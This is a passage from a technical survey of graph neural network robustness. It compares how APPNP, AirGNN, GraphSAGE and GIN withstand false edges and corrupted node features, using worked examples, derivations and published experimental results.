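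| Model | Cora, 25% | Cora, 50% | Cora, 75% | Citeseer, 25% | Citeseer, 50% | Citeseer, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 54.1 | 33.6 | 22.9 | 56.2 | 42.4 | 32.0 |
| APPNP | 56.1 | 33.2 | 15.6 | 60.2 | 51.0 | 40.2 |

On Cora, APPNP starts two points ahead of GCN and ends seven behind, where its accuracy is about that of random guessing among seven classes. On Citeseer, it stays ahead of GCN throughout. On PubMed, APPNP scores 39.94% at both higher budgets with no variation between runs, which suggests it put every node in the same class.

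### What the share costs when a node's own features are false

Under attack B, where the target's own value is false, a plain average gives 0.5, but APPNP gives

$$0.9\cdot 0.5 + 0.1\cdot(-1) = 0.35.$$

Under attack B, the 10% share that helped under attack A reintroduces the false value. At $\alpha=0.9$, the result is 0.96 under A and $-0.85$ under B.

Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off in real graphs. They gave 10% of the nodes in Cora, Citeseer and PubMed features drawn from a standard normal distribution, then measured accuracy separately on these abnormal nodes and the normal ones. They repeated each test with ten random choices of abnormal nodes.

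The experiment compared APPNP, GCN and GCNII, each with and without residual connections, at depths up to 16 layers. GCNII is a deep version of GCN that feeds the initial features back in at every layer. APPNP kept a two-layer network $f$ at every depth and added only propagation steps, whereas each extra layer in GCN and GCNII also added learned weights.

Without residual connections, adding layers at first greatly improved accuracy on abnormal nodes, but it reduced accuracy on normal nodes beyond two layers for GCN and GCNII and beyond ten for APPNP. With residual connections, accuracy on normal nodes kept rising with depth in APPNP and GCNII, but abnormal nodes gained little. Residual connections didn't help GCN's normal nodes in the same way, which Liu and colleagues attributed to an unsuitable form of residual connection.

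*Appendix for Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual* reports APPNP's accuracy on Cora with and without its residual connection. When 10% of nodes had corrupted features, APPNP correctly classified 17.0% of these abnormal nodes with the residual and 44.2% without it. On normal nodes, accuracy was 71.2% with the residual and 70.9% without it. The residual therefore lowered accuracy on abnormal nodes by 27 points and barely raised it on normal ones, though the gain on normal nodes grew to about three points when 30% of nodes were corrupted.

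The small example shows why repeated averaging repairs a false feature and a residual connection prevents the repair. Suppose the three neighbours stay at 1 while the target repeats its update under attack B. Plain averaging takes the target from 0.5 to 0.875 and eventually to 1, so the false value disappears. APPNP takes it from 0.35 to 0.65 and then settles at 0.74, because the false value returns at every step. If the target's false value is $-M$ instead of $-1$, APPNP settles at

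$$\frac{0.675-0.1M}{0.775},$$

which turns negative once $M$ exceeds 6.75.

The random features in this experiment were probably very large compared with real ones. A vector of 1,433 standard normal values has a Euclidean norm of about 38. If Liu and colleagues scaled each paper's features to add up to 1, as Klicpera and colleagues did, a real feature vector had a norm of at most 1. The experiment therefore tests extreme corruption, and an attacker who can change only a few words may do far less damage.

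Liu and colleagues explain the trade-off through Laplacian smoothing, which makes linked nodes more alike by reducing

$$\frac12\,\text{tr}\big(Z^\top(I-\hat{A})Z\big)=\frac12\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\Big\|\frac{Z_u}{\sqrt{d_u+1}}-\frac{Z_v}{\sqrt{d_v+1}}\Big\|^2.$$

One gradient step of size 1 on this expression replaces $Z$ by $\hat{A}Z$, the averaging that GCN uses. Averaging removes a value that stands out from its surroundings, but too much of it removes the differences between classes as well. APPNP guards against this by adding a penalty for moving away from the initial predictions:

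$$\frac{\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)}\|Z-H\|_F^2+\frac12\,\text{tr}\big(Z^\top(I-\hat{A})Z\big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. A gradient step of size $1-\alpha$ is then exactly the APPNP step. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *Towards Understanding Graph Neural Networks*, show that the whole spreading phase solves this one problem by gradient descent, and that the limit given above is its exact solution.

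The penalty for moving away from the initial prediction applies to every node, including those whose initial prediction is wrong. Because the penalty is squared, it pulls hardest on the nodes that have moved furthest, and nodes with corrupted features are the ones that most need to move.

Later theory supports the benefit for normal nodes. *Residual connections provably mitigate oversmoothing in graph neural networks* (2025) proves that residual connections slow oversmoothing in deep networks for a wide class of random weight matrices.

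### How AirGNN limits the pull of the initial prediction

AirGNN replaces the squared penalty by the plain distance between each node's current and initial predictions. It minimises

$$\lambda\sum_v\|Z_v-H_v\| + (1-\lambda)\,\text{tr}\big(Z^\top(I-\hat{A})Z\big).$$

The difference is like that between a mean and a median. A squared penalty pulls a value back harder the further it moves, while a plain distance pulls with the same force at any distance. Under the plain distance, a node can therefore move far from a bad initial prediction without being pulled back harder.

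The plain distance has no gradient at $Z_v=H_v$, so Liu and colleagues alternate between two operations. The first is a gradient step of size $\gamma$ on the smoothing term alone:

$$Y = Z^{(k)}-2\gamma(1-\lambda)(I-\hat{A})Z^{(k)}.$$

With $\gamma=1/(2(1-\lambda))$ this is simply $Y=\hat{A}Z^{(k)}$. The other operation, called a proximal step, looks for a point that is close to both $Y_v$ and the initial prediction:

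$$Z_v^{(k+1)}=\arg\min_{z}\Big\{\lambda\|z-H_v\|+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|z-Y_v\|^2\Big\}.$$

The best point lies on the line between $H_v$ and $Y_v$, so it can be written as $z=H_v+\beta(Y_v-H_v)$ with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Let $r=\|Y_v-H_v\|$. The expression to minimise becomes

$$\lambda\beta r+\frac{(1-\beta)^2r^2}{2\gamma}.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives $1-\beta=\gamma\lambda/r$. If $r$ is smaller than $\gamma\lambda$, the best choice is $\beta=0$. The weight in AirGNN's update rule is therefore $\beta_v=\max(1-\gamma\lambda/r,\,0)$.

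AirGNN starts from the neighbourhood's prediction $Y_v$ and moves a distance $\gamma\lambda$ towards the node's initial prediction, stopping there if the two are less than $\gamma\lambda$ apart. APPNP instead moves a fixed fraction of the distance between them.

The small example here uses $\gamma\lambda=0.075$ (so $\lambda\approx 0.13$). Under attack A, the average is 0.6 and the initial prediction is 1, so the distance is 0.4 and $\beta=1-0.075/0.4=0.8125$. The result is $0.1875\cdot 1+0.8125\cdot 0.6=0.675$. Under attack B, the average is 0.5 and the initial prediction is $-1$, so the distance is 1.5 and $\beta=0.95$. The result is $0.05\cdot(-1)+0.95\cdot 0.5=0.425$.

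The next table also shows where each method settles if the neighbours keep their values and only the target repeats its update.

| Method | A, one step | A, settled | B, one step | B, settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| APPNP, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| AirGNN, $\gamma\lambda=0.075$ | 0.675 | 0.59 | 0.425 | 0.90 |

AirGNN beats APPNP under both attacks here, though the result under A depends on the chosen settings. Its advantage under B is more fundamental. If the target's own value is $-M$, AirGNN settles at 0.90 no matter how large $M$ is, because the initial prediction never shifts the output by more than 0.075 per step.

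### How AirGNN performs on false features

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues corrupted randomly chosen test nodes after training, so these are evasion tests. They tuned $\lambda$ on clean validation data and ran ten spreading steps. The table shows their results on Cora with random features, as percentages of nodes classified correctly.

| Share of nodes corrupted | APPNP, abnormal | APPNP without residual, abnormal | AirGNN, abnormal | APPNP, normal | APPNP without residual, normal | AirGNN, normal |
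|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.7 | 46.9 | 47.4 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 44.2 | 43.3 | 71.2 | 70.9 | 74.1 |
| 20% | 19.3 | 38.1 | 36.2 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| 30% | 17.8 | 35.4 | 33.7 | 53.0 | 49.7 | 52.7 |

On abnormal nodes, AirGNN does about as well as a version of APPNP without the residual connection. Its advantage over that version is on normal nodes, where its accuracy is three points higher at every level of corruption shown. AirGNN loses little accuracy on clean graphs. It scores 83.9% on Cora, compared with 84.2% for APPNP, and does slightly better than APPNP on Citeseer and PubMed. But it still misclassifies more than half of the corrupted nodes, and its accuracy on normal nodes drops steeply as their neighbours become corrupted.

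The test with deliberately chosen feature changes used Nettack on 40 random test nodes per graph, with budgets of up to 80 changes per target. Liu and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't tabulate them. AirGNN was the most accurate model under attack on all three citation graphs, ahead of GCN, GAT, GCNII and APPNP, and its lead widened as the budget grew. The MLP was the most vulnerable, as expected, because it uses only the attacked features. With 40 targets, each node counts for 2.5 percentage points, so small gaps between the curves mean little.

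The AirGNN paper reports how much of the initial prediction the model kept in its last step, $1-\beta_v$, averaged separately over abnormal and normal nodes. The percentages below are for two settings, one with random features on 10% of nodes and the other with 80 Nettack changes per target.

| Kind of node | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, abnormal | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
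| Random features, normal | 7.6 | 19.3 | 13.1 |
| Nettack, abnormal | 1.3 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Nettack, normal | 7.8 | 31.1 | 17.4 |

AirGNN reduces the weight of false features, as intended, but less under Nettack than under random noise, probably because Nettack's chosen word changes leave the initial prediction closer to the neighbourhood's. Nettack computed its changes on a surrogate model, so an attacker working on AirGNN itself might find more effective ones. The limit on the false features' pull would still hold, but even a small pull can flip a node near the boundary between two classes.

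AirGNN also needs neighbours that can correct the error, and its rule doesn't remove the problem of having too few. If a node has only one neighbour, its own current value gets half the weight in the average, and the other half depends on that neighbour. When Ngo and colleagues attacked the features of other GNNs, they succeeded on 94.9% of low-degree targets and 11.9% of high-degree ones.

In the appendix's tests on five larger graphs, AirGNN did well at moderate noise, but its accuracy fell quickly when the share of corrupted nodes became very high. Liu and colleagues explain that a $\lambda$ tuned on clean data is then far from the best value. On Coauthor CS, a graph of researchers linked by joint papers, retuning $\lambda$ on a corrupted validation set greatly improved accuracy on both normal and abnormal nodes.

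That remedy requires labelled validation nodes corrupted in the same way as the test nodes. A defender who doesn't know whether an attack is under way will not have them. Someone comparing models should therefore report AirGNN with the clean $\lambda$ and treat a retuned version as a best case.

In 2024, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a different kind of noise, adding Gaussian noise to the features of every node and training the models on the noisy data. At the highest noise level, AirGNN scored 65.4% on Cora and APPNP 61.8%, but on Citeseer AirGNN scored 33.4% and APPNP 36.6%. These scores are averages over 100 runs, though results varied by around ten points between runs. AirGNN's lead on corrupted features therefore depends partly on the corrupted nodes having mostly clean neighbors.

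In the same test, GCN reached only 28.4% on Cora, so APPNP is not weak against noisy features in general. When every node is noisy, averaging over many nodes cancels some of the noise, and APPNP averages over more nodes than a two-layer GCN. APPNP is weak specifically when a node's own features are far more misleading than those of the nodes around it.

### Does the design explain AirGNN's lead under structural attack?

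Wu and colleagues ranked AirGNN first on Cora and Citeseer under Metattack, which changed only edges, although Liu and colleagues designed AirGNN to handle false features. Its rule measures the distance between a node and its neighbourhood but can't determine which of them is wrong. If an attacker surrounds a target with false neighbours, AirGNN treats the target's correct prediction as suspect and gives it less weight.

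Whether AirGNN resists adversarial edges better than APPNP depends on how far the attack has moved the neighbourhood average. If the average has moved a distance $r$, APPNP moves it back by $\alpha r$ and AirGNN by $\gamma\lambda$. With the example's settings, AirGNN's correction is larger when $r$ is below 0.75, and APPNP's is larger above that. Four false neighbours bring the plain average to 0, APPNP to 0.10 and AirGNN to 0.075. With ten, the results are $-0.43$, $-0.29$ and $-0.35$.

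AirGNN's lead is therefore plausible for weak attacks, such as Metattack with at most 10% of edges, but it may not hold under stronger ones. Tuning could also explain part of the lead. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, normal Citeseer nodes kept 19% to 31% of their initial prediction, well above APPNP's usual 10%, while normal Cora nodes kept about 8%. This explanation fits Wu's results under Nettack, where AirGNN beat APPNP by more than ten points on Citeseer and was slightly behind on Cora, but it doesn't fit AirGNN's fall to 30% on PubMed.

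A design aimed at false edges would change the smoothing term, the other half of the objective. *Elastic Graph Neural Networks* (2021), from the same research group, does this by penalizing large differences between linked nodes less heavily. Nodes joined by a false edge can then stay different, while correct edges still smooth the predictions. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' Metattack tests on Cora with a budget of 50%, this model scored 45.2%, twelve points more than APPNP. The comparison did not include AirGNN.

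A penalty on plain distances limits the influence of each false edge but doesn't eliminate it, so many false edges pulling in the same direction can still bias the estimates. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) identifies this bias and attributes the similar robustness of several defended models to this kind of penalty. The paper proposes a penalty designed to reduce the bias, and warns that defended GNNs easily perform worse than an MLP under adaptive attacks.

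Where $\beta_v=0$ in AirGNN, a small change to the neighbourhood has no effect on the node in that step, so an adaptive attack that relies on gradients, such as PR-BCD, gets no signal from it. A larger change could still push the distance past the threshold and affect the prediction. A fair test would therefore also try changing whole edges, or use a smoothed version of the rule to find candidates. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on several defences, but not on APPNP or AirGNN.

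Both of AirGNN's uses also assume homophily. In a heterophilous graph, a clean target of value 1 can have three neighbours of value $-1$. The average over all four nodes is $-0.5$, and AirGNN raises the target's result only to $-0.425$, discarding a correct initial prediction because the neighbours' values differ from it. APPNP with $\alpha=0.9$ would keep the prediction, with a result of 0.85. Liu and colleagues list heterophilous graphs as an open question, along with attacks that change features and edges together.

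### Successors

More recent designs also give each node its own share but set it differently. In *Adaptive Initial Residual Connections for GNNs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Shirzadi, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025), the model learns each node's share from its initial features. A variant that needs less computation ranks the nodes by PageRank, a measure of how central a node is, and gives a small top group one fixed share and the rest another. Both variants resist oversmoothing, and the paper proves that differences between linked nodes don't vanish with depth under certain conditions on the weights.

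The gains on heterophilous graphs are large. On Squirrel, the PageRank variant reached 49.0% accuracy, compared with 28.8% for GCNII and 27.2% for GCN. These are clean accuracies from experiments on oversmoothing and classification, not attacks. The learned variant could even help an attacker who changes a node's features, because the changes also affect how much weight the model gives those features. AirGNN at least compares the features with those of the neighbourhood. In the PageRank variant, an attacker could try to change a node's share by adding edges.

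*Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution*, the source of the 2024 tests above, instead changes the edge weights. Its version for structural attacks weights each edge by the similarity of the two nodes' original features. After an adaptive poisoning attack with 1,000 edge changes on Cora, it scored 70.7% and GCN scored 49.0%, although each figure comes from a single run. For noisy features, Liu, Chen and colleagues use a different version, which on sparse graphs adds connections between nodes that share no edge. Feature similarity can reveal a false edge only when the features are reliable, so a defender who faces both threats can't rely on one version to handle both.

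## What to expect from GraphSAGE and GIN

GraphSAGE has separate weights for a node's own features, so false neighbours cannot dilute them. In most tests on small graphs, this makes it harder to attack with false edges than GCN. Random sampling probably contributes little to this advantage. GIN adds up its neighbours' features instead of averaging them, so its output also depends on how many edges a node has. One false edge to a well-connected node can in principle hurt GIN far more than it would hurt a model that averages, but experiments so far don't show that GIN is generally less robust than GCN.

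### Own features beside the neighbour average

GraphSAGE joins a node's vector and the average of its neighbours' vectors end to end, then multiplies the result by a weight matrix $W$. If $W_1$ is the part of $W$ that meets the node's own vector and $W_2$ the part that meets the average, this equals

$$W_1 h_v + W_2\,\text{mean}\{h_u : u\in N(v)\}.$$

With a single feature, the two matrices become two numbers, which we set to $\alpha$ for the node itself and $1-\alpha$ for the neighbour average. In the small example with equal weights ($\alpha=0.5$), the false neighbour in attack A lowers the neighbour average from 1 to 0.5, so the result is $(1+0.5)/2=0.75$. Attack B changes the target's own value to $-1$ but not its neighbours' values, so the result is $(-1+1)/2=0$. A plain average gave 0.6 under attack A and 0.5 under attack B. GraphSAGE therefore does better than the plain average under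 the false edge but much worse under the false feature, the same trade-off as in APPNP.

If GraphSAGE gives the target's own value a share $\alpha$, the result is $1-(1-\alpha)/2$ under attack A and $1-2\alpha$ under attack B. At $\alpha=0.25$, the share that a plain average gives the target before the attack, these are 0.625 and 0.5. The result under A is still slightly better than the plain average's 0.6, because adding a false neighbour to a plain average also cuts the target's own share from 1/4 to 1/5. In GraphSAGE that share doesn't depend on the number of neighbours.

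When the node's own weight $\alpha$ is at least one half, no number of false neighbours of value $-1$ can flip the result. ChebNet lacks this guarantee because its neighbours' total weight grows with their number. GraphSAGE's average still doesn't protect against extreme values. When the node and its neighbours' average have equal weight, one false neighbour of value $-7$ brings the result to zero, compared with $-4$ for the plain average.

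A second layer weakens the protection because the target's own vector already includes information from the false neighbour. In the example, 12.5% of GraphSAGE's result comes through the false edge after one layer and 18.75% after two, compared with 20% and 24% for the plain average.

### Theorem 3 and its assumptions

Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this argument for two layers, as Theorem 3 of their paper. They compare two linear layers:

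$$f_s = \bar{A}_s X W, \qquad f = \big((1-\alpha)\bar{A}+\alpha I\big) X W.$$

Multiplying by $\bar{A}_s$ averages over a node and its neighbours together, while $\bar{A}$ averages over the neighbours only. The theorem concerns a network of two such layers with no nonlinear function between them. After training, the attacker makes one change to the target's edges, involving another node of degree $d_a$. If the change increases the attacker's loss (the negative of the margin), then it increases the loss strictly less with $f$ than with $f_s$, provided that

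$$h > \frac{1}{C} \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha > \frac{1}{1+d_a},$$

where $h$ is the homophily and $C$ the number of classes. The first condition means that edges join nodes of the same class more often than chance would.

Raising $\alpha$, the weight on a node's own features, reduces the damage because a false neighbour can affect the target only through edges, and each step along an edge multiplies that neighbour's influence by $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ the model ignores edges, so a false edge has no effect.

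The second condition depends on how many links the node used by the attacker has. $\alpha$ must exceed 0.2 if the node has four links and 0.5 if it has only one. Zhu and colleagues remark that the two layers are identical at $\alpha=1/(1+d_a)$, but this is strictly true only for nodes with exactly $d_a$ neighbours.

The assumptions about features matter more. In the theorem, every node's features are a constant plus an extra amount for its true class, so they always indicate the correct class and a model can rely on them without losing accuracy. On the real Cora graph, however, the MLP that Zhu and colleagues trained on features alone classified only 64.4% of the target nodes correctly. The theorem also sets $\alpha$ by hand, whereas GraphSAGE has to learn $W_1$ and $W_2$. If the training graph is clean and homophilous, the neighbour average is a very good predictor, so training is likely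 to give it a lot of weight.

The idea of keeping a node's own features separate from its neighbours' came from work on heterophily. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Heimann and colleagues, 2020) tested models on artificial versions of Cora with different levels of homophily. At $h=0.7$, GCN scored 84.5% and GraphSAGE 85.1%. At $h=0.1$, GCN fell to 37.1% and GraphSAGE only to 72.9%, close to the 74.9% of an MLP. These results don't show that GraphSAGE would have the same advantage under a targeted attack, even though false edges make the target's neighbourhood look heterophilous. The models in the experiment trained on the heterophilous graph, so they could learn to rely less on neighbours everywhere. A model under a targeted attack learned its weights on a graph where most neighbours are reliable, and must then classify a node whose neighbours are not.

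### How well the design holds up in experiments

GraphSAGE kept about twice as many correct predictions as GCN when Zhu and colleagues poisoned Cora with Nettack. They also tested four models outside the eight that use other ways to keep a node's own features separate from its neighbors'. Under Nettack, all four beat GCN on all three citation graphs, but by widely varying margins. On Cora they kept between 21.7% (GPRGNN) and 47.2% (CPGNN), compared with 18.3% for GCN, and on PubMed between 13.9% and 60.0%, compared with 5.6%. Under Metattack on Citeseer, however, GPRGNN scored 35.3% and GCN 49.4%. Keeping a node's own features separate allows a model to rely on them, but evidently some trained models don't do so.

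The design also helped on the two graphs with low homophily. On a Facebook graph, where about half the edges join nodes of the same class, GraphSAGE classified 33.9% of the poisoned targets correctly, while GCN classified none correctly. On a patent graph, GraphSAGE got 16.7% right and GCN 2.2%. The MLP did better than both models on each graph.

GraphSAGE combines well with at least one defence. GCN-SVD replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation before training, which removes many of the irregular edges that Nettack adds. With GraphSAGE in place of GCN, the defended model correctly classified 71.7% of the Cora targets instead of 53.3%, and 67.8% of the Citeseer targets instead of 28.9%. These attacks did not account for the defence, so an adaptive attacker could well do more damage.

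The clearest evidence against GraphSAGE comes from the largest graph, ogbn-arxiv, which has 169,343 papers in 40 classes. Ngo and colleagues ran two gradient-based attacks on it. The table shows the percentage of targets each model misclassified when the attacker made the changes after training.

| Attack | Changes per target | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 1 | 23.3 | 20.7 |
| PR-BCD | 5 | 39.3 | 28.0 |
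| SGA | 1 | 36.7 | 40.7 |
| SGA | 5 | 58.7 | 71.3 |

Ngo and colleagues computed PR-BCD on a GCN, which may explain why it transfers poorly to GraphSAGE. Li and colleagues designed SGA for large graphs, usually with SGC as the surrogate. If SGA were more effective against any model here, it should have been GCN, yet GraphSAGE did almost 13 points worse than GCN at five changes. Possibly a paper's own features are a weaker guide when there are 40 classes, so training shifts weight to the paper's neighbours. Comparing GraphSAGE with an MLP on the same targets would help to check this.

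### What sampling does to a false edge

GraphSAGE also samples neighbours, and the effect of this on robustness depends heavily on the target's degree. If a target has four true neighbours and one false one, and GraphSAGE draws 25 times from these five with replacement, the chance that it never draws the false neighbour is $(4/5)^{25}$, or 0.4%. Some implementations take all the neighbours when there are fewer than the sample size, so they would always include the false one here.

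When a target has 499 true neighbours and one false one, a sample of 25 without repeats includes the false neighbour only 5% of the time, but gives it a weight of 1/25 when it does. Its average weight is $0.05\cdot 0.04=0.002$, the same 1/500 it would have without sampling. Sampling therefore concentrates the false neighbour's influence in a few of the draws without reducing its expected influence.

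Sampling neighbours can correct a prediction that the full average gets wrong, but it can also spoil one that the full average gets right. Suppose a target has four true neighbours of value 1 and two false neighbours of value $-1$, and ignore its own features. The full average is 1/3, so the prediction is correct. A sample of three contains both false neighbours in 4 of the 20 possible cases, and the prediction is then wrong. With two true and four false neighbours, the full average is always wrong, while the sample is right 20% of the time. If the defender takes a majority vote over many samples, the prediction in both cases matches that of the full average again.

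Sampling might still improve robustness through its effect on training. *Attack Graph Convolutional Networks by Adding Fake Nodes* (2018) argues that it works like dropping random edges at each training step, which had been found to make GCN somewhat more robust. The paper tested GraphSAGE on a graph of 232,965 Reddit posts. Changing existing edges lowered accuracy on single targets only from 98% to 95%, while adding fake nodes lowered it to 7%. The model used a GCN-style aggregator, which mixes a node's own features with those of its neighbours, so separate weights can't explain the small drop from changing edges. But the posts have about 100 links each on average, so a few false edges wouldn't much change an average over all neighbours, even without sampling. The test can't show that sampling helped without a comparison to an unsampled model under the same attack.

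Early attacks also didn't account for neighbourhood sampling. *GraphDefense* (2019) noted that nobody had yet developed an attack for sampled neighbourhoods and that sampling complicates the gradients. An attacker can now handle this by averaging gradients over many samples, so a test that uses only one sample per gradient step may overstate the model's robustness.

Most of the GraphSAGE results in the main comparisons probably involve no effective sampling. Zhu and colleagues averaged over all neighbours. Ngo and colleagues used the software library PyTorch Geometric, whose standard GraphSAGE layer averages over every neighbour it receives unless the user adds a separate sampler. Wu and colleagues describe their GraphSAGE as sampling-based, but samples of 10 or 25 would still include all the neighbours of nearly every Cora node. On Amazon Photo, with 31 neighbours per product, sampling would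 make a real difference.

### GIN adds up its neighbours

GIN's rule with $\epsilon=0$ adds a node's value to those of its neighbours. In the small example, the sum is 4 on the clean graph, 3 after attack A and 2 after attack B. The table compares this sum with the two kinds of averaging and leaves out GIN's multi-layer perceptron.

| Change to the graph | Plain average | GraphSAGE, equal weights | GIN |
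|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| One false neighbour (A) | 0.6 | 0.75 | 3 |
| False own value (B) | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| One extra true neighbour | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Four false neighbours | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |

An extra true neighbour leaves both averages at 1 but moves the sum to 5. GIN therefore reacts to the number of edges as well as to the neighbours' features. To fool a model that averages, an attacker has to find neighbours with misleading features, but adding ordinary neighbours might be enough to fool GIN if it has learned that nodes with larger sums belong to another class.

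However, GIN's sum isn't necessarily easier to flip than a plain average. If the sign of the result decides the class, both reach zero at the fourth false neighbour, because dividing by the number of values never changes the sign. GIN becomes more fragile only when the size of the sum matters, as it can once the multi-layer perceptron has learned its own thresholds.

The parameter $\epsilon$ lets GIN adjust the weight of a node's own features. With $\epsilon=3$, the clean sum is 7, and an attacker needs seven false neighbours to cancel it. But $\epsilon$ is the same for all features, and because the neighbours' total has no limit, enough false neighbours will always outweigh the clean sum.

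### Well-connected false neighbours and normalisation

The size of the sum matters more in the second layer, where GIN adds up vectors that are already sums. Suppose each of the target's three true neighbours also has three neighbours, and every node starts with the value 1. After one layer, the target and its three neighbours each have the value 4. After two layers, the target has the value $4+3\cdot 4=16$.

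Now the attacker links the target to a hub of value $-1$ with 19 other neighbours of value $-1$. After the first layer, the target has the value 3 and the hub has $-20+1=-19$. After the second, the target has

$$3+12-19=-4,$$

so a single edge has flipped the result. Two rounds of plain averaging would leave the target at about 0.54. A false neighbour with only one other link, also of value $-1$, would barely trouble GIN, lowering the result from 16 to 14.

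GIN and GCN are therefore vulnerable to opposite kinds of attack. Nettack, whose surrogate weights neighbours as GCN does, tends to choose poorly connected nodes, which are the least harmful ones for GIN in this example. Part of GIN's resilience in the tests by Ngo and colleagues may come from this choice of nodes. An attack computed on GIN itself could choose hubs instead. No comparison of the eight models has yet tested how much this matters in trained GINs.

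Dividing each sum by the node's own degree removes the problem but turns GIN into a model that averages. Dividing every sum by the same number across the whole graph has a different effect. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* bounds the expected squared change in a network's output after an attack on the edges. For two layers, the bound contains a factor $C^2$, where $C$ is here the most that one aggregation step can lengthen a vector. GCN's $\hat{A}$ never lengthens a vector, so $C=1$. For GIN's $A+I$, $C$ is between 11 and 101 if the best-connected node has 100 neighbours, so $C^2$ is at least 121.

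The paper mentions dividing by the largest degree to keep $C$ small. This would shrink the bound, but it would also shrink all the scores in the same proportion, and the learned weights could scale them back up. The hub in the example would still outweigh the true neighbours. A large bound for GIN partly reflects its larger scores and doesn't by itself mean that more predictions flip.

Batch normalisation, which many GINs use between layers, has the same limitation. After training, it rescales each feature in the same way for all nodes, so hubs still have larger values than other nodes. It does help with training, and GIN needs the help on dense graphs. On Amazon Photo, with 31 neighbours per node, two rounds of summing make the values about a thousand times larger. This growth could be one reason GIN failed to learn that graph in the study by Wu and colleagues, even without an attack.

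### Whether expressive power must cost robustness

Xu and colleagues chose the sum because it can distinguish neighbourhoods that have the same average. This ability could plausibly make a model easier to attack. An attacker gains nothing by turning one neighbourhood into another if the model gives both the same vector, so a model that distinguishes more neighbourhoods may react to more of an attacker's changes.

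Even when GIN's sum distinguishes two neighbourhoods, the later layers can assign both to the same class. The difference between the sums can also be small, since multiplying every sum by 0.001 would preserve all the distinctions. Any loss of robustness comes from training, because a more expressive model has more irrelevant differences to learn to ignore, and 20 labels per class may be too few for that.

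Research on counting patterns in graphs supports this view. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Campi, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) examined PPGN and I²-GNN, which can distinguish more graphs than GIN can. In theory, both can count triangles, which GIN cannot do in general, and I²-GNN can also count any pattern of four nodes. The researchers trained both models on random graphs with 30 nodes, then changed edges one at a time to make the predicted count as wrong as possible. They recomputed the true count after each change, so an attack succeeded only if the model's prediction was wrong for the changed graph.

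The attacks often succeeded. On a scale where 1 means success on every graph at every budget, attacks on I²-GNN scored 0.88 for cycles of four nodes and 0.20 for triangles. Both models also miscounted on new graphs of a different kind, without any attack. The models failed because training hadn't taught them to count as well as their design allows. In this task, better counting would have made them more robust, and a model that had learned to count correctly would have withstood every attack.

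GIN did badly in a test of random noise. *How Robust Are Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noise?* (Fox and Rajamanickam, 2019) used a ring of 999 nodes with 333 identical five-node "houses" attached. The model had to identify each node's position in the structure, such as the roof of a house, with node degree as the only feature. On the clean graph, a three-layer GIN was almost perfect, even with one labelled node per class. When the researchers added random edges equal to 25% of the original number and retrained the model, its average F1 score fell below 50%.

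That is a steep fall for untargeted noise, but in this task GIN has only the graph's structure to rely on. At 25% noise, about half the nodes gain at least one false edge, and nearly every node has one within the three hops the model uses. Each false edge also changes the degree feature of both nodes it connects. On Cora, by contrast, false edges would leave the word features of each paper intact. Fox and Rajamanickam tested no other model, so the result doesn't show that GIN handles such noise worse than GCN or GraphSAGE.

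Some of the loss came from limited training data. At 15% noise, adding labels from the same graph helped up to about 64 per class, after which the median F1 score levelled off at 70% to 72%. At high noise, also training on a second, fully labelled noisy graph helped much more. It raised the median score by up to 59% in relative terms when the false edges joined nodes at most two hops apart, and by up to 26% when they could join any two nodes. GIN can evidently learn to disregard some false edges if it is trained on enough examples of them.

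### Attacks on GIN's usual task

GIN's main use is classifying whole graphs, such as molecules. After the last layer, a pooling step combines all the node vectors into one, usually by taking their sum, average or maximum. With sum pooling, GIN adds things up twice. If every node has the value 1, one GIN layer followed by sum pooling gives

$$n + 2|E|$$

for a graph with $n$ nodes and $|E|$ edges. One extra edge raises this by 2, however large the graph. Average pooling would spread the increase over all the nodes, making it $2/n$. If the model also averaged over neighbours, the extra edge would change nothing in this example.

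Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling*, reach a similar conclusion for attacks on features. Under these attacks, their bound for GIN grows with the number of edges for sum pooling and with the largest degree for maximum pooling. They conclude that no single kind of pooling is best for every graph and attack. Two GINs with the same layers can therefore differ in robustness because of pooling, a step that node classification doesn't use.

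In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018), Dai, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that needed only the model's predicted labels, and it worked against both node and graph classifiers. *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2022) attacked GCN, GIN and other graph classifiers with full access to the trained models. The damage varied with the dataset and the model. The IGNN classifier resisted changes to edges comparatively well but was more vulnerable to changes to features. Neither study supports a fixed ranking of GIN and GCN by robustness.

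How to interpret such results also depends on what a changed edge means. In a molecule, an edge is a chemical bond, and altering it can produce a substance with different properties, so a model that then changes its prediction may be right. Campi and colleagues avoided this problem by recomputing the true count, but a molecule's toxicity can't be recomputed so easily.

### The claim that local aggregation makes both models weak

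Wu and colleagues describe GraphSAGE and GIN as highly vulnerable and attribute this to the models' reliance on local aggregation. They argue that APPNP and AirGNN depend less on any single neighbour because they spread information across the graph.

Reach can't explain the differences between the models' results. Two-layer GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and GAT models all use information from two hops away, yet GAT came first in most of the Nettack tests. The researchers also use reach to explain the results for ChebNet, which can reach further than GCN with the same number of layers but still usually came last.

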